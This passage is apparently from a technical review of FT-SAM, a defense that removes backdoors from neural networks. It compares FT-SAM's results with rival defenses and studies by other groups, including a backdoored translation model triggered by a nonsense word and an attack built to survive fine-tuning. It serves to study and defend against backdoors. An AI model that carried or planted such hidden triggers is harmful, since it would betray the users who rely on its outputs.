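| GTSRB | VGG19-BN | 97.01 | 96.96 | 96.78 | 45.95 | 0.48 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PreAct-ResNet18 | 56.35 | 55.75 | 52.18 | 41.76 | 1.16 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG19-BN | 50.98 | 51.64 | 50.68 | 52.19 | 1.49 |

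Blended and SSBA are the only attacks that survived plain fine-tuning in all six settings. The lowest ASR after plain fine-tuning for either attack was 56.21%, for blended on CIFAR-10 with VGG19-BN. The LF attack also survived on PreAct-ResNet18, where its ASR after plain fine-tuning was 84 to 94% on the three datasets. On VGG19-BN, the LF attack failed even before any defense was applied, with an ASR of 13.83% on CIFAR-10, 7.73% on Tiny ImageNet and 0.42% on GTSRB. Those three cases can't show whether a defense works, but they are included in the averages.

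BadNets looked easy to remove on CIFAR-10, but plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 45.77% on GTSRB with PreAct-ResNet18 and 99.45% on Tiny ImageNet with VGG19-BN. FT-SAM reduced these to 0.17% and 0.14%. The input-aware attack was harder to remove on CIFAR-10, where plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 65.85%, than on Tiny ImageNet, where plain fine-tuning removed it with both networks. A ranking of attacks by difficulty therefore holds only for a given network and image set, except for the two or three attacks that resist plain fine-tuning everywhere.

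The GTSRB results for VGG19-BN appear to contain another copying error. For the input-aware attack, the accuracy and ASR after plain fine-tuning (91.34% and 19.54%) are the same as on CIFAR-10, while every other plain fine-tuning accuracy on GTSRB is above 97%. This affects one entry in eight and doesn't change the comparison.

### Tiny ImageNet and what DER hides

On Tiny ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18, FT-SAM lowers the average ASR from 89.64% to 1.16%, while plain fine-tuning lowers it only to 41.76%. But FT-SAM also lowers the average accuracy from 56.35% to 52.18%, compared with 55.75% after plain fine-tuning, and it is less accurate than plain fine-tuning on all eight attacks. Zhu and colleagues describe the overall result as a slight drop in accuracy with a remarkably high DER.

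FT-SAM has a high DER of 0.922, compared with 0.736 for plain fine-tuning. But DER counts one point of accuracy the same as one point of ASR, so FT-SAM's 4.17-point loss in accuracy lowers its score by only about 0.02, even though the model gets about 7% fewer images right than before.

Three of the attacks make the price easy to see, because plain fine-tuning had already removed the backdoor.

| Attack | ASR after FT | ASR after FT-SAM | ACC after FT | ACC after FT-SAM | DER after FT | DER after FT-SAM |
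|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 0.44 | 0.21 | 55.56 | 51.91 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Input-aware | 0.68 | 1.01 | 57.86 | 52.69 | 0.993 | 0.966 |
| WaNet | 0.18 | 0.79 | 57.37 | 54.32 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

Here FT-SAM loses 3 to 5 points of accuracy with no benefit. Defenders can't avoid this loss by choosing the right method for each attack, because they don't know which attack they face. Using FT-SAM on a model that turns out to be clean would presumably reduce accuracy by a similar amount.

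The score can also reward a useless model. Against the blended attack on Tiny ImageNet, a model that guessed at random among the 200 classes would have an accuracy and an ASR of 0.5% each, giving it a DER of about 0.71. Plain fine-tuning, which preserves accuracy but not security, scores 0.548. In practice, the ABL defense reduced several of the VGG19-BN models on CIFAR-10 to exactly 10% accuracy, the rate for random guessing among ten classes, and still scored 0.575 against the blended attack.

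DER also ignores what happens to triggered images once they stop going to the attacker's class. Wu and colleagues track this with robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their correct class, and combine it with clean accuracy in a robust improvement rate (RIR):

RIR = [max(0, rise in robust accuracy) − max(0, fall in ACC) + 1] / 2

If a defended model reads a stop sign with a trigger sticker as a yield sign, and yield is not the attacker's class, the defense succeeds by attack success rate (ASR) but fails by robust accuracy. Across the defenses in the benchmark, the share of triggered images assigned to neither the attacker's class nor the correct one rose with the number of classes, from smallest on CIFAR-10 to largest on Tiny ImageNet. The low ASR on Tiny ImageNet therefore probably overstates the repair most.

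On this image set, FT-SAM ended only one point of accuracy below plain fine-tuning with VGG19-BN, so a large loss is not inevitable. The perturbation radius was 8 for PreAct-ResNet18 and 6 for VGG19-BN, and a radius below 8 might have saved some accuracy on PreAct-ResNet18 as well.

### The seven rival defenses

Zhu and colleagues compared FT-SAM with seven other defenses as well as plain fine-tuning. The figures are averages for PreAct-ResNet18.

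| Defense | Method | CIFAR-10 ACC | CIFAR-10 ASR | Tiny ImageNet ACC | Tiny ImageNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP (fine-pruning) | removes neurons that clean images don't activate, then fine-tunes | 92.14 | 21.72 | 48.23 | 21.04 |
| NAD | fine-tunes one copy and uses it as a teacher for another | 91.49 | 23.69 | 49.05 | 25.02 |
| NC | searches for a possible trigger and retrains the model to ignore it | 87.89 | 63.38 | 54.73 | 49.01 |
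| ANP | masks the neurons whose perturbation raises the loss most | 90.80 | 30.12 | 42.27 | 14.05 |
| i-BAU | looks for input changes that fool the model and unlearns them | 88.19 | 5.73 | 52.42 | 60.54 |
| AC | filters the poisoned data by activation patterns and trains from scratch | 68.05 | 74.08 | 49.05 | 87.92 |
| ABL | uses the speed at which the loss falls to isolate poisoned images, then unlearns them | 65.51 | 23.37 | 47.67 | 3.71 |
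| FT-SAM | | 92.10 | 2.47 | 52.18 | 1.16 |

FT-SAM has the lowest average ASR on both image sets, and only FP has higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, by 0.04 points. i-BAU comes closest to FT-SAM on CIFAR-10, where it removes most backdoors but lowers accuracy by three points. It fails on Tiny ImageNet, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger images make its optimization harder.

Other defences sometimes beat FT-SAM on individual attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, NC had a higher DER than FT-SAM against blended, SSBA and Trojan, and against blended and SSBA it also had higher accuracy and an equal or lower ASR. On CIFAR-10, NC did not change the accuracy or ASR of the LF, SSBA and WaNet models. It first tests whether a model has a backdoor, so it probably classified these models as clean. NC works very well when it finds the trigger, but its average obscures the difference between these cases and the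 ones it misses.

Outperforming AC and ABL, the weakest baselines, is poor evidence for FT-SAM. Both methods receive the whole poisoned training set, which should give them more to work with than a defender who holds 2,500 clean images, yet their models average 68% and 66% accuracy on CIFAR-10. These low accuracies probably reflect how the methods were run in these experiments as much as the methods themselves.

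### Less clean data, and a misaligned baseline

A real defender may not have 2,500 clean images, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with 5,000 and with 500. They kept ρ at 2 throughout. These are averages over the ten attacks, calculated from their results:

| Clean images | ACC after FT | ACC after FT-SAM | ASR after FT | ASR after FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 92.24 | 92.46 | 33.26 | 2.29 |
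| 2,500 (5%) | 91.83 | 92.10 | 38.81 | 2.47 |
| 500 (1%) | 91.12 | 90.38 | 48.30 | 2.18 |

FT-SAM's ASR hardly depends on the amount of clean data. Its accuracy falls by about two points between 5,000 images and 500, and at 500 images it is less accurate than plain fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning gets weaker as the data shrink, but doubling the sample from 2,500 to 5,000 images still left an ASR of 77.20% for blended, 69.22% for LF and 65.32% for SSBA. More data helped most clearly against the input-aware backdoor, where the ASR fell from 65.85% to 10.44%.

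Plain fine-tuning gave erratic results against Trojan, leaving an ASR of 99.61% with 5,000 clean images, 35.50% with 2,500 and 99.70% with 500. There is no obvious reason for the middle amount to work best, so the 35.50% in the main results may be a lucky run. Zhu and colleagues report one figure per case with no measure of spread. A few repeated runs would show how many of the other intermediate values are equally unstable.

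The first row of the results table gives figures for models before any defense. For SIG, SSBA, Trojan and WaNet, these figures do not match those in the main CIFAR-10 comparison.

| Attack | ACC / ASR before defense, main comparison | ACC / ASR before defense, clean-data table |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 84.49 / 97.87 | 92.65 / 95.89 |
| SSBA | 92.88 / 97.07 | 84.49 / 97.87 |
| Trojan | 93.47 / 99.99 | 92.88 / 97.07 |
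| WaNet | 92.80 / 98.90 | 93.47 / 99.99 |

The baseline figures, measured before any defense, seem to include an extra pair of numbers at SIG that pushes the later ones a column to the right. The accuracy and ASR after each defense are unaffected, but DER measures the fall from the baseline, so it is wrong for SIG and the three attacks after it. With 2,500 images, the DER for SIG after plain fine-tuning is given as 0.940 but should be 0.961, because the wrong baseline makes a six-point gain in accuracy look like a loss. For the other three attacks, the error is about 0.01 or less. Plain fine-tuning and FT-SAM share the same wrong baseline, so their order barely changes. The same shifted figures recur in the results for pruning and for a weight penalty, so the comparisons below use ASR and accuracy.

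### Ordinary SAM and a plain weight penalty

Zhu and colleagues also ran ordinary SAM on the ten CIFAR-10 backdoors to see what FT-SAM gains by scaling the perturbation to the size of each weight. Ordinary SAM had an average ASR of 4.19%, compared with 2.47% for FT-SAM and 38.81% for plain fine-tuning. Its average accuracy was 91.01%, about one percentage point below FT-SAM's.

Ordinary SAM accounts for roughly 95% of the reduction in ASR beyond plain fine-tuning. The scaling made its biggest difference on the Trojan attack, where it lowered the ASR from 14.02% to 4.12%. On the blended attack, ordinary SAM did better, with an ASR of 2.44% against 4.91% with scaling. The figures support the claim that scaling preserves a little more accuracy and helps with some attacks, but not Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that it is necessary.

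They also replaced SAM with a penalty γ‖w‖² added to the loss, which pulls all weights toward zero. This is a useful control because they argue that FT-SAM works by shrinking the large weights behind the backdoor.

| Attack | γ = 0.001: ACC / ASR | γ = 0.005: ACC / ASR | γ = 0.01: ACC / ASR | FT-SAM: ACC / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 90.69 / 1.27 | 89.24 / 1.33 | 88.99 / 0.80 | 92.21 / 1.63 |
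| Blended | 92.77 / 74.13 | 91.80 / 7.73 | 89.13 / 1.24 | 92.44 / 4.91 |
| Input-aware | 93.97 / 10.55 | 93.67 / 10.76 | 92.07 / 11.06 | 93.76 / 1.07 |
| LF | 92.40 / 85.36 | 91.75 / 33.13 | 90.54 / 13.59 | 91.07 / 3.81 |
| SSBA | 92.37 / 67.56 | 91.69 / 9.24 | 89.04 / 2.58 | 92.12 / 2.80 |
| Trojan | 92.70 / 26.38 | 92.23 / 11.03 | 89.62 / 9.98 | 92.75 / 4.12 |

At γ = 0.005, the penalty shrinks the weights a hundred times as strongly as the weight decay in the main experiments. It removes much of every backdoor while lowering accuracy by at most about 2.6 points, which makes it a far stronger baseline than plain fine-tuning. But no single value of γ matches FT-SAM. At γ = 0.01, the LF backdoor still has an ASR of 13.59%, and accuracy on several other attacks has already fallen to about 89%. At γ = 0.05, accuracy falls to between 28% and 49%. Shrinking all the weights therefore explains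 some of FT-SAM's effect, and explaining the rest requires the measurements of individual neurons.

### Pruning followed by fine-tuning

Several defenses prune a network and then fine-tune it to recover the lost accuracy. Zhu and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning step with FT-SAM in two of them, FP and ANP. For ANP, they kept the mask in place during fine-tuning. The table gives the ASR for four of the eight attacks tested, and the last column averages all eight.

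| Treatment | Blended | CLA | LF | SSBA | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT alone | 82.22 | 10.76 | 93.89 | 90.04 | 43.93 |
| Pruning, then FT | 8.32 | 78.72 | 21.32 | 20.27 | 18.52 |
| Pruning, then FT-SAM | 5.42 | 33.76 | 17.42 | 14.73 | 9.84 |
| ANP alone | 57.38 | 0.18 | 26.38 | 16.18 | 26.73 |
| ANP, then FT | 42.28 | 6.44 | 63.33 | 35.46 | 18.85 |
| ANP, then FT-SAM | 2.57 | 2.09 | 4.00 | 4.16 | 1.99 |
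| FT-SAM alone | 4.91 | 3.52 | 3.81 | 2.80 | 2.44 |

After FP's pruning step, every attack except SIG still had an ASR of 97% or more. Pruning did lower the accuracy to between 75% and 85%, and plain fine-tuning afterwards was much more effective on blended, LF and SSBA than it was on the unpruned models. This fits the idea that fine-tuning needs errors to correct before it can move a model far enough to remove a backdoor. CLA doesn't fit, because the unpruned model lost its backdoor easily, while the pruned one kept an ASR of 78.72% after plain fine-tuning and 33.76% after FT-SAM.

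FT-SAM did better than plain fine-tuning after either kind of pruning. But FP's pruning step made FT-SAM worse, raising its average ASR on these eight attacks from 2.44% to 9.84%. ANP lowered the average slightly, to 1.99%, but also reduced accuracy by about 0.6 points, so FT-SAM seems to work well without pruning.

Plain fine-tuning after ANP also strengthened some backdoors that ANP had weakened, even though the clean training images contained no triggers. The attack success rate rose from 26.38% to 63.33% for LF and from 16.18% to 35.46% for SSBA.

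### Attacks that ignore the defense, and settings the authors chose

None of the ten attackers knew about FT-SAM. They designed their triggers to escape human inspection or earlier defenses, so a low ASR for these attacks is evidence only about attackers who haven't adapted to FT-SAM. An attacker who expects sharpness-aware fine-tuning could train the backdoor to withstand it. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) describes an attack built to persist through fine-tuning and includes a SAM-based defense among its tests.

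Zhu and colleagues also chose the settings for their own method and the methods they compared it with. On PreAct-ResNet18, they adjusted ρ for each dataset but ran most competing methods with the benchmark's default settings. They did raise ANP's pruning threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 after the recommended value failed to remove backdoors. They ran plain fine-tuning at a single learning rate, 0.01.

The learning rate used for plain fine-tuning may matter. Min and colleagues tried rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 on CIFAR-10 with a similar network, aiming for a clean accuracy of around 92%. They found that plain fine-tuning effectively weakened BadNets, blended and SSBA at poisoning ratios of 10% or more, whereas Zhu and colleagues found ASRs of 82.22% for blended and 90.04% for SSBA at 10%. The disagreement might come from the learning rate or from how each group trained its backdoored models. At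 5% poisoning, both groups found that plain fine-tuning fails against blended and SSBA, but they disagree about CLA. Min and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning effectively weakened it, while Zhu and colleagues found that its ASR was still 96.29%. The blended and SSBA runs at 5% are therefore better evidence for FT-SAM's advantage than the headline comparison at 10%, where a better-tuned baseline might have closed part of the gap.

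## Comparisons run by other research groups

Other groups have since run FT-SAM while developing their own defenses and attacks. They agree that FT-SAM weakens almost every ordinary backdoor, but disagree on how much it lowers accuracy and how far it outperforms plain fine-tuning. Differences in settings probably explain most of the disagreement.

### FIP, a defense that penalizes sharpness directly

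The largest outside comparison comes from a competitor. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a method called FIP. Like FT-SAM, it fine-tunes the backdoored model on clean images and aims for a flat minimum. Instead of computing the gradient at perturbed weights, it adds two penalties to the loss:

L(w) + a · Tr(F) + (b/2) · Σᵢ F̄ᵢ (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²

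Here a and b are constants and F is the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of ggᵀ over clean images, where g is the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to an image's correct label. The trace of F is the average squared length of g. If the trace is small, slight changes to the weights barely affect the model's predictions on clean images.

Karim and colleagues originally wanted to penalize the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, but finding it at every step takes too much computation. They replaced it with the trace of the Hessian, which is at least as large if no eigenvalue is negative, and then replaced the Hessian with F. F is a poor substitute for the Hessian when the model is confident. In the single-weight classifier at w = 7, the second derivative is about 0.0009 but the squared gradient is about 0.0000008, roughly a thousand times smaller. Clean images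 that the model classifies confidently therefore add almost nothing to the penalty, and most of it comes from images the model gets wrong.

The last term protects clean accuracy. The backdoored model's weights are w̄, and F̄ᵢ measures how strongly weight i affects predictions on clean images. Changing a weight that matters for clean images raises the loss a lot, while changing one that mainly affects the model's response to the trigger raises it very little. Continual-learning researchers use the same formula, called elastic weight consolidation, to stop a network from forgetting an earlier task.

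FIP's main results come from its fast version, which writes each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ and changes only the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. These values set how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of its input. A convolutional layer with 128 input channels, 256 output channels and 5 × 5 filters has 819,200 weights but only 256 singular values.

Karim and colleagues also removed parts of FIP to see what each contributes. Before any defense, ASR averaged 99.7% and accuracy 91.9% over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, as calculated from their results.

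| Version of FIP | ASR (%) | ACC (%) | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast version | 1.5 | 89.6 | 20.8 |
| Tuning all weights | 1.8 | 89.1 | 91.7 |
| Fast version without the Tr(F) penalty | 4.6 | 90.0 | 14.4 |
| Fast version without the protective term | 1.4 | 86.9 | 18.6 |

Without the sharpness penalty, FIP still lowers the ASR from 99.7% to 4.6%. Most of this reduction therefore comes from ordinary fine-tuning of the singular values with the protective term, and the sharpness penalty lowers the ASR by about three more percentage points.

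### FT-SAM's results in the FIP experiments

Karim and colleagues compared FT-SAM with FIP on four image sets. One of them, ImageNet, has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes and is much larger than any set in the original FT-SAM experiments. The table gives the average fall in ASR and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Image set | Attacks | Fall in ASR, FT-SAM | Fall in ACC, FT-SAM | Fall in ASR, FIP | Fall in ACC, FIP |
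|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 94.29 | 4.53 | 95.86 | 2.28 |
| GTSRB | 11 | 96.07 | 3.58 | 97.51 | 1.47 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 93.91 | 5.85 | 96.10 | 3.08 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 94.80 | 4.24 | 95.44 | 2.40 |

FT-SAM removes backdoors nearly as well as FIP but reduces accuracy about twice as much. The same pattern holds for individual attacks on CIFAR-10. ISSBA is another name for SSBA, and CLB is another name for CLA.

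| Attack | ASR / ACC before | ASR / ACC after FT-SAM | ASR / ACC after FIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 100 / 94.11 | 2.13 / 88.93 | 0.38 / 92.17 |
| ISSBA | 99.80 / 92.80 | 3.68 / 88.51 | 4.24 / 90.18 |
| SIG | 100 / 88.64 | 0.73 / 83.38 | 0.92 / 86.73 |
| CLB | 100 / 92.78 | 1.89 / 87.18 | 2.04 / 91.37 |

FT-SAM has the lower ASR on three of the four, but loses 4 to 6 points of accuracy on all four. The protective term seems to explain why FIP loses less accuracy. On the eight attacks in the earlier comparison, FT-SAM's average accuracy was 87.1%, close to the 86.9% FIP reached without the term. A defender could add the same term to FT-SAM.

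Two attacks that Zhu and colleagues had not tried were harder to remove. The composite attack (CBA), which builds its trigger by mixing features of ordinary images, still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 18.81% after FT-SAM and 14.60% after FIP. FBA, which operates on the network's deep features, still had an ASR of 10.36% after FT-SAM.

Karim and colleagues also purified models that had no backdoor, which shows how much accuracy is lost when FT-SAM is used as a precaution. FT-SAM reduced accuracy from 95.21% to 93.80% on CIFAR-10, from 97.87% to 95.32% on GTSRB, from 62.56% to 59.08% on Tiny ImageNet and from 77.06% to 71.63% on ImageNet. FIP reduced it by between 1.1 and 2.9 points on the same models.

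### Very little clean data, and very heavy poisoning

FT-SAM appears to have used 500 clean images in the CIFAR-10 comparison, since its figures match those for 500 images in a separate test of sample size. That test used the BadNets attack on a model with 92.96% accuracy.

| Clean images | ASR / ACC after FT-SAM | ASR / ACC after FIP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.46 / 74.10 | 7.38 / 83.82 |
| 50 | 8.51 / 83.63 | 5.91 / 86.82 |
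| 100 | 7.38 / 83.71 | 4.74 / 86.90 |
| 250 | 5.16 / 84.52 | 4.61 / 87.08 |
| 500 | 3.74 / 86.17 | 1.86 / 89.32 |

With only one image per class, FT-SAM reduced the attack success rate to about 10%, but it lost 19 points of accuracy.

FT-SAM also greatly reduced accuracy under heavy poisoning. When the attacker poisoned half the training set with the blended attack, FT-SAM lowered the attack success rate to 2.97%, but accuracy fell from 83.28% to 65.70%. With FIP, accuracy fell only to 76.37%.

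The small clean sample explains only part of FT-SAM's accuracy loss in these experiments. Zhu and colleagues also tried 500 clean images, and accuracy fell by 2.9 points on BadNets and 2.6 on blended, compared with 6.8 and 5.2 for Karim and colleagues. Both groups used a learning rate of 0.01 for 100 epochs, but Karim and colleagues halved the batch size to 128, which doubles the number of updates. Karim and colleagues also give no value for ρ and don't mention scaling the perturbation to the size of each weight, so they may have run ordinary SAM. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary SAM reduced accuracy by about one point more than FT-SAM did.

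### Where the triggered images end up

Karim and colleagues also measured how often a purified model classifies triggered images correctly, a measure similar to robust accuracy in BackdoorBench. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, this rate averaged 76.0% after plain fine-tuning, 78.2% after FT-SAM and 79.4% after FIP.

The SIG results show why the measure is useful. FT-SAM reduced the attack's ASR to 0.73%, but the model classified only 57.64% of the triggered images correctly, against 83.38% of the clean ones. About 42% of the triggered images therefore went to a class that was neither correct nor the attacker's. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with the backdoor, since SIG's stripes probably make a small photograph harder for any network to classify.

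### Beyond image classification

Karim and colleagues are among the few to have tested FT-SAM outside ordinary image classification. On three datasets of photographs with several objects each, the trigger was a particular combination of objects. FT-SAM lowered the ASR from about 85% to between 14% and 18%, only 1.4 to 3.3 points below the ASR after plain fine-tuning. On two video datasets, FT-SAM lowered the ASR from about 80% to 14.7% and 10.4%. Both kinds of backdoor were therefore harder to remove completely than most backdoors in image classifiers.

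The comparison also included an English–German translation model that the attacker had trained to produce a wrong translation when the input contained a nonsense word such as "bb". Both the attack and the model's ordinary quality were measured with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference. On triggered sentences, where the reference was the attacker's chosen output, FT-SAM lowered the score from 99.2 to 6.1 and FIP lowered it to 3.0. On clean sentences, the score fell only from 27.0 to 26.2 with FT-SAM and to 26.6 with FIP. Results from one small translation model are weak evidence of whether the method would work on a large language model.

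### Run time

Karim and colleagues report that FIP takes 20.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 and that FT-SAM takes almost five times as long, or roughly 100 seconds. They attribute the difference to SAM's extra pass through the network. The extra pass can account for a factor of about two, and FT-SAM also ran for 100 epochs while FIP ran for 50. The version of FIP that tunes every weight takes 91.7 seconds, so most of FIP's speed comes from tuning only the singular values. The 20.8 seconds exclude the initial decomposition, which takes 3.63 seconds.

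For small image classifiers, the difference in running time is between seconds and a couple of minutes, so few defenders would choose a method for its speed.

### An unreliable row for plain fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning does surprisingly well in these experiments. Across seven CIFAR-10 attacks, it left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 6.0%, compared with 3.0% for FT-SAM, and had slightly higher accuracy than FT-SAM. Against the blended attack, fine-tuning left an ASR of 4.81%, while Zhu and colleagues found 82.22%.

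These figures deserve little weight, however. Three of the seven ASR values match those of a different defense, ANP, to two decimals. On GTSRB, nine of the fourteen figures for plain fine-tuning differ from ANP's by a whole number of percentage points, which would almost never happen with independent measurements. A mistake in assembling the tables might explain this. A better test of plain fine-tuning has to come from another source.

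### A much smaller perturbation

In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham and colleagues developed a backdoor meant to survive fine-tuning. They tested the same defenses on it and, for comparison, on ordinary backdoors. They had no reason to make FT-SAM look weak on the ordinary backdoors, since beating a strong defense makes their attack more impressive.

The comparison covers plain fine-tuning at two learning rates and FT-SAM at the lower one. The table gives accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) for a ResNet18 network. ImageNet-10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

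| Image set | Attack | FT, rate 0.005: ACC / ASR | FT, rate 0.01: ACC / ASR | FT-SAM, rate 0.005: ACC / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 90.17 / 14.08 | 88.68 / 1.79 | 90.25 / 2.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 91.07 / 58.30 | 89.79 / 8.48 | 90.60 / 33.13 |
| GTSRB | BadNets | 97.30 / 93.31 | 97.21 / 3.09 | 97.36 / 0.20 |
| GTSRB | Blended | 97.19 / 52.74 | 96.46 / 1.86 | 95.44 / 7.12 |
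| GTSRB | SIG | 95.95 / 2.86 | 93.41 / 0.14 | 95.47 / 1.29 |
| ImageNet-10 | BadNets | 73.27 / 6.71 | 51.38 / 10.47 | 37.08 / 6.79 |
| ImageNet-10 | Blended | 72.35 / 2.91 | 59.00 / 6.88 | 66.08 / 1.41 |
| ImageNet-10 | SIG | 75.38 / 1.67 | 55.50 / 7.82 | 63.31 / 5.00 |

At the same learning rate, FT-SAM clearly beats plain fine-tuning on the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB backdoors that plain fine-tuning fails to remove. But doubling the learning rate of plain fine-tuning helps about as much as switching to SAM. On CIFAR-10, the higher learning rate lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of the blended backdoor from 58.30% to 8.48%, while FT-SAM left it at 33.13%. The input-aware backdoor on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 13.79% after FT-SAM, compared with 1.07% in the original tests.

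On two other networks, FT-SAM looks worse still. In nine of twelve combinations of network, image set and attack, its ASR was higher than that of plain fine-tuning, though some of the gaps were tiny. The large ones were on GTSRB:

| Network | Attack | FT, rate 0.01: ACC / ASR | FT-SAM, rate 0.005: ACC / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Blended | 95.67 / 47.22 | 92.91 / 85.86 |
| ResNet-20 | SIG | 94.76 / 6.23 | 93.52 / 40.52 |
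| VGG-16 | Blended | 95.15 / 17.06 | 96.00 / 21.34 |
| VGG-16 | SIG | 94.69 / 0.62 | 95.46 / 64.18 |

These comparisons change both the learning rate and the optimizer. Given how much the rate mattered for ResNet18, FT-SAM might well have won at 0.01. But on the ResNet-20 models, FT-SAM lost more accuracy and removed less of the backdoor, so a lower rate is unlikely to fully explain the result.

The perturbation radius probably matters more. Pham and colleagues set ρ to 0.05, the usual default for ordinary SAM. Zhu and colleagues used 0.5 for ordinary SAM and 2 for adaptive SAM, so Pham's radius was ten times smaller if they ran the ordinary version and forty times smaller if they ran the adaptive one. Small values also left some of the blended backdoor in place in Zhu and colleagues' own tests.

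The three groups' tests of FT-SAM against the blended attack on CIFAR-10, all at a poisoning ratio of 10%, differ in several ways at once:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Karim and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 2, adaptive | not stated | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Epochs | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Clean images | 2,500 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Blend ratio | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
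| ASR after FT-SAM | 4.91 | 2.13 | 33.13 |
| Fall in accuracy | 1.00 | 5.18 | 1.02 |

Pham and colleagues therefore tested a much milder treatment than Zhu and colleagues proposed, so their 33.13% is not a failed replication of the original result. It is still a warning for defenders, because someone who replaced their optimizer with SAM and kept the default radius would lose one point of accuracy, see nothing wrong, and leave a backdoor that works on a third of triggered images.

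### The collapse on ImageNet-10

On ImageNet-10, FT-SAM reduced the accuracy of the BadNets model from 89.65% to 37.08%. Plain fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 also caused a large drop, to 51.38%, so the problem isn't specific to SAM. At the learning rate FT-SAM used, plain fine-tuning reduced accuracy only to 73.27%.

The image set has only 10,041 training images, so the defender's 5% share is about 500 images, or 50 per class. CIFAR-10 models tolerate samples that small, so other factors must contribute. A network trained on fewer than 10,000 images may have fitted them closely without learning features that generalize well. New images would then produce large errors, and the resulting updates could overwrite what the network had learned.

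The ASR of 6.79% for this model means very little, because a ten-class model that gets 63% of images wrong would put about 7% of all images in the attacker's class by chance. The DER is still 0.70, which again hides the problem.

### Clean images the model has never seen

Pham et al. and Zhu et al. both tested plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images and a learning rate of 0.01. Against the Blended attack, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 8.48% in Pham et al. and 82.22% in Zhu et al., even though Zhu et al. trained for twice as many epochs.

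Pham and colleagues set their clean images aside before training, so their model had never seen them, whereas the models of Zhu and colleagues had seen theirs. New images should make a stalled model start changing again, and they seem to have done so here. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the networks, training schedules and blend ratios also differed between the studies.

*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wei and colleagues also found that the effectiveness of purification can vary a lot with the source and distribution of the defender's clean data. Real defenders seem more likely to be in Pham's position than in Zhu's, because someone who downloads a model usually lacks its training set and has to collect images elsewhere. Those images might differ from the training data in style or subject. FT-SAM's advantage over plain fine-tuning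 may therefore be smaller than the original FT-SAM experiments suggest.

### Low poisoning ratios

Min and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning barely weakened the BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning ratio of 1%. When Pham and colleagues tested the same attack at the same ratio, plain fine-tuning left an ASR of only 2.98%, and FT-SAM left 4.01%. Their backdoor was weaker before fine-tuning, with an ASR of 75.11%, and their clean images were new to the model.

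FT-SAM's own results are more consistent at this ratio. Zhu and colleagues' average over ten attacks was close to Pham's figure for BadNets. On GTSRB, plain fine-tuning left the BadNets backdoor with an ASR of 8.29%. FT-SAM removed the backdoor completely, but its accuracy was about one point lower.

Min and colleagues proposed feature shift tuning to separate the features that overlap at low poisoning ratios. As Song and colleagues summarize it, the method moves the weights of the final classifier away from their backdoored values. The earlier layers then have to produce different features to classify clean images correctly, which should break the link between the trigger and the target class. FT-SAM instead perturbs weights throughout the network according to their size and gradient, and relies on the clean loss to shift the features.

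### Evaluation standards

The spread in these results is typical of the field. Song and colleagues cite a survey by Abad and colleagues, which found that papers on backdoor defenses differ widely in their experimental protocols, metrics, assumptions about the attacker and hyperparameters. BackdoorBench makes comparisons fairer by giving every attack and defense a common implementation, but the same group developed both BackdoorBench and FT-SAM, so its figures for FT-SAM are not independent confirmation.

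Research groups that use a common implementation must also choose what to measure. Song and colleagues argue that overall clean accuracy can hide serious damage to individual classes. They define the preservation loss of a class as the fall in its clean accuracy after purification, or zero if its accuracy rises. With C equally large classes, a class that loses δ points lowers overall accuracy by only δ/C points, and a gain in another class can cancel that drop.

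Their opening example uses CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and a defense called D3, which pushes a model away from its backdoored weights. D3 reduced the attack success rate of an input-aware backdoor to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points of accuracy in each of three repetitions. Across their experiments, the damaged classes varied from test to test and were not always the attacker's target, so a defender can't rely on checking a few suspicious classes.

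The original FT-SAM results on Tiny ImageNet show a 4.17-point loss in accuracy, which could likewise mean that each of the 200 classes lost about four points, or that about 15 classes dropped to zero while the rest stayed the same.

In the clean-label tests, gains in overall accuracy may also have hidden losses in some classes. After FT-SAM, the SIG model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.49% to 91.16%, so DER includes no penalty for lost accuracy. If the backdoored model had misclassified every clean airplane and the purified one got 90% of them right, the airplanes alone would have added 9 points. The actual gain was 6.67 points, so the other nine classes would have lost about 2.6 points on average. Zhu and colleagues would need to report accuracy by class to show whether this happened.

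## Measurements of neuron weights and gradients

Zhu and colleagues argue that a backdoor relies on neurons with large weights, whose response to the trigger overrides the features of the actual image, and that FT-SAM works by shrinking those weights. They measured the network's weights and gradients to support this.

### Trigger-activated change

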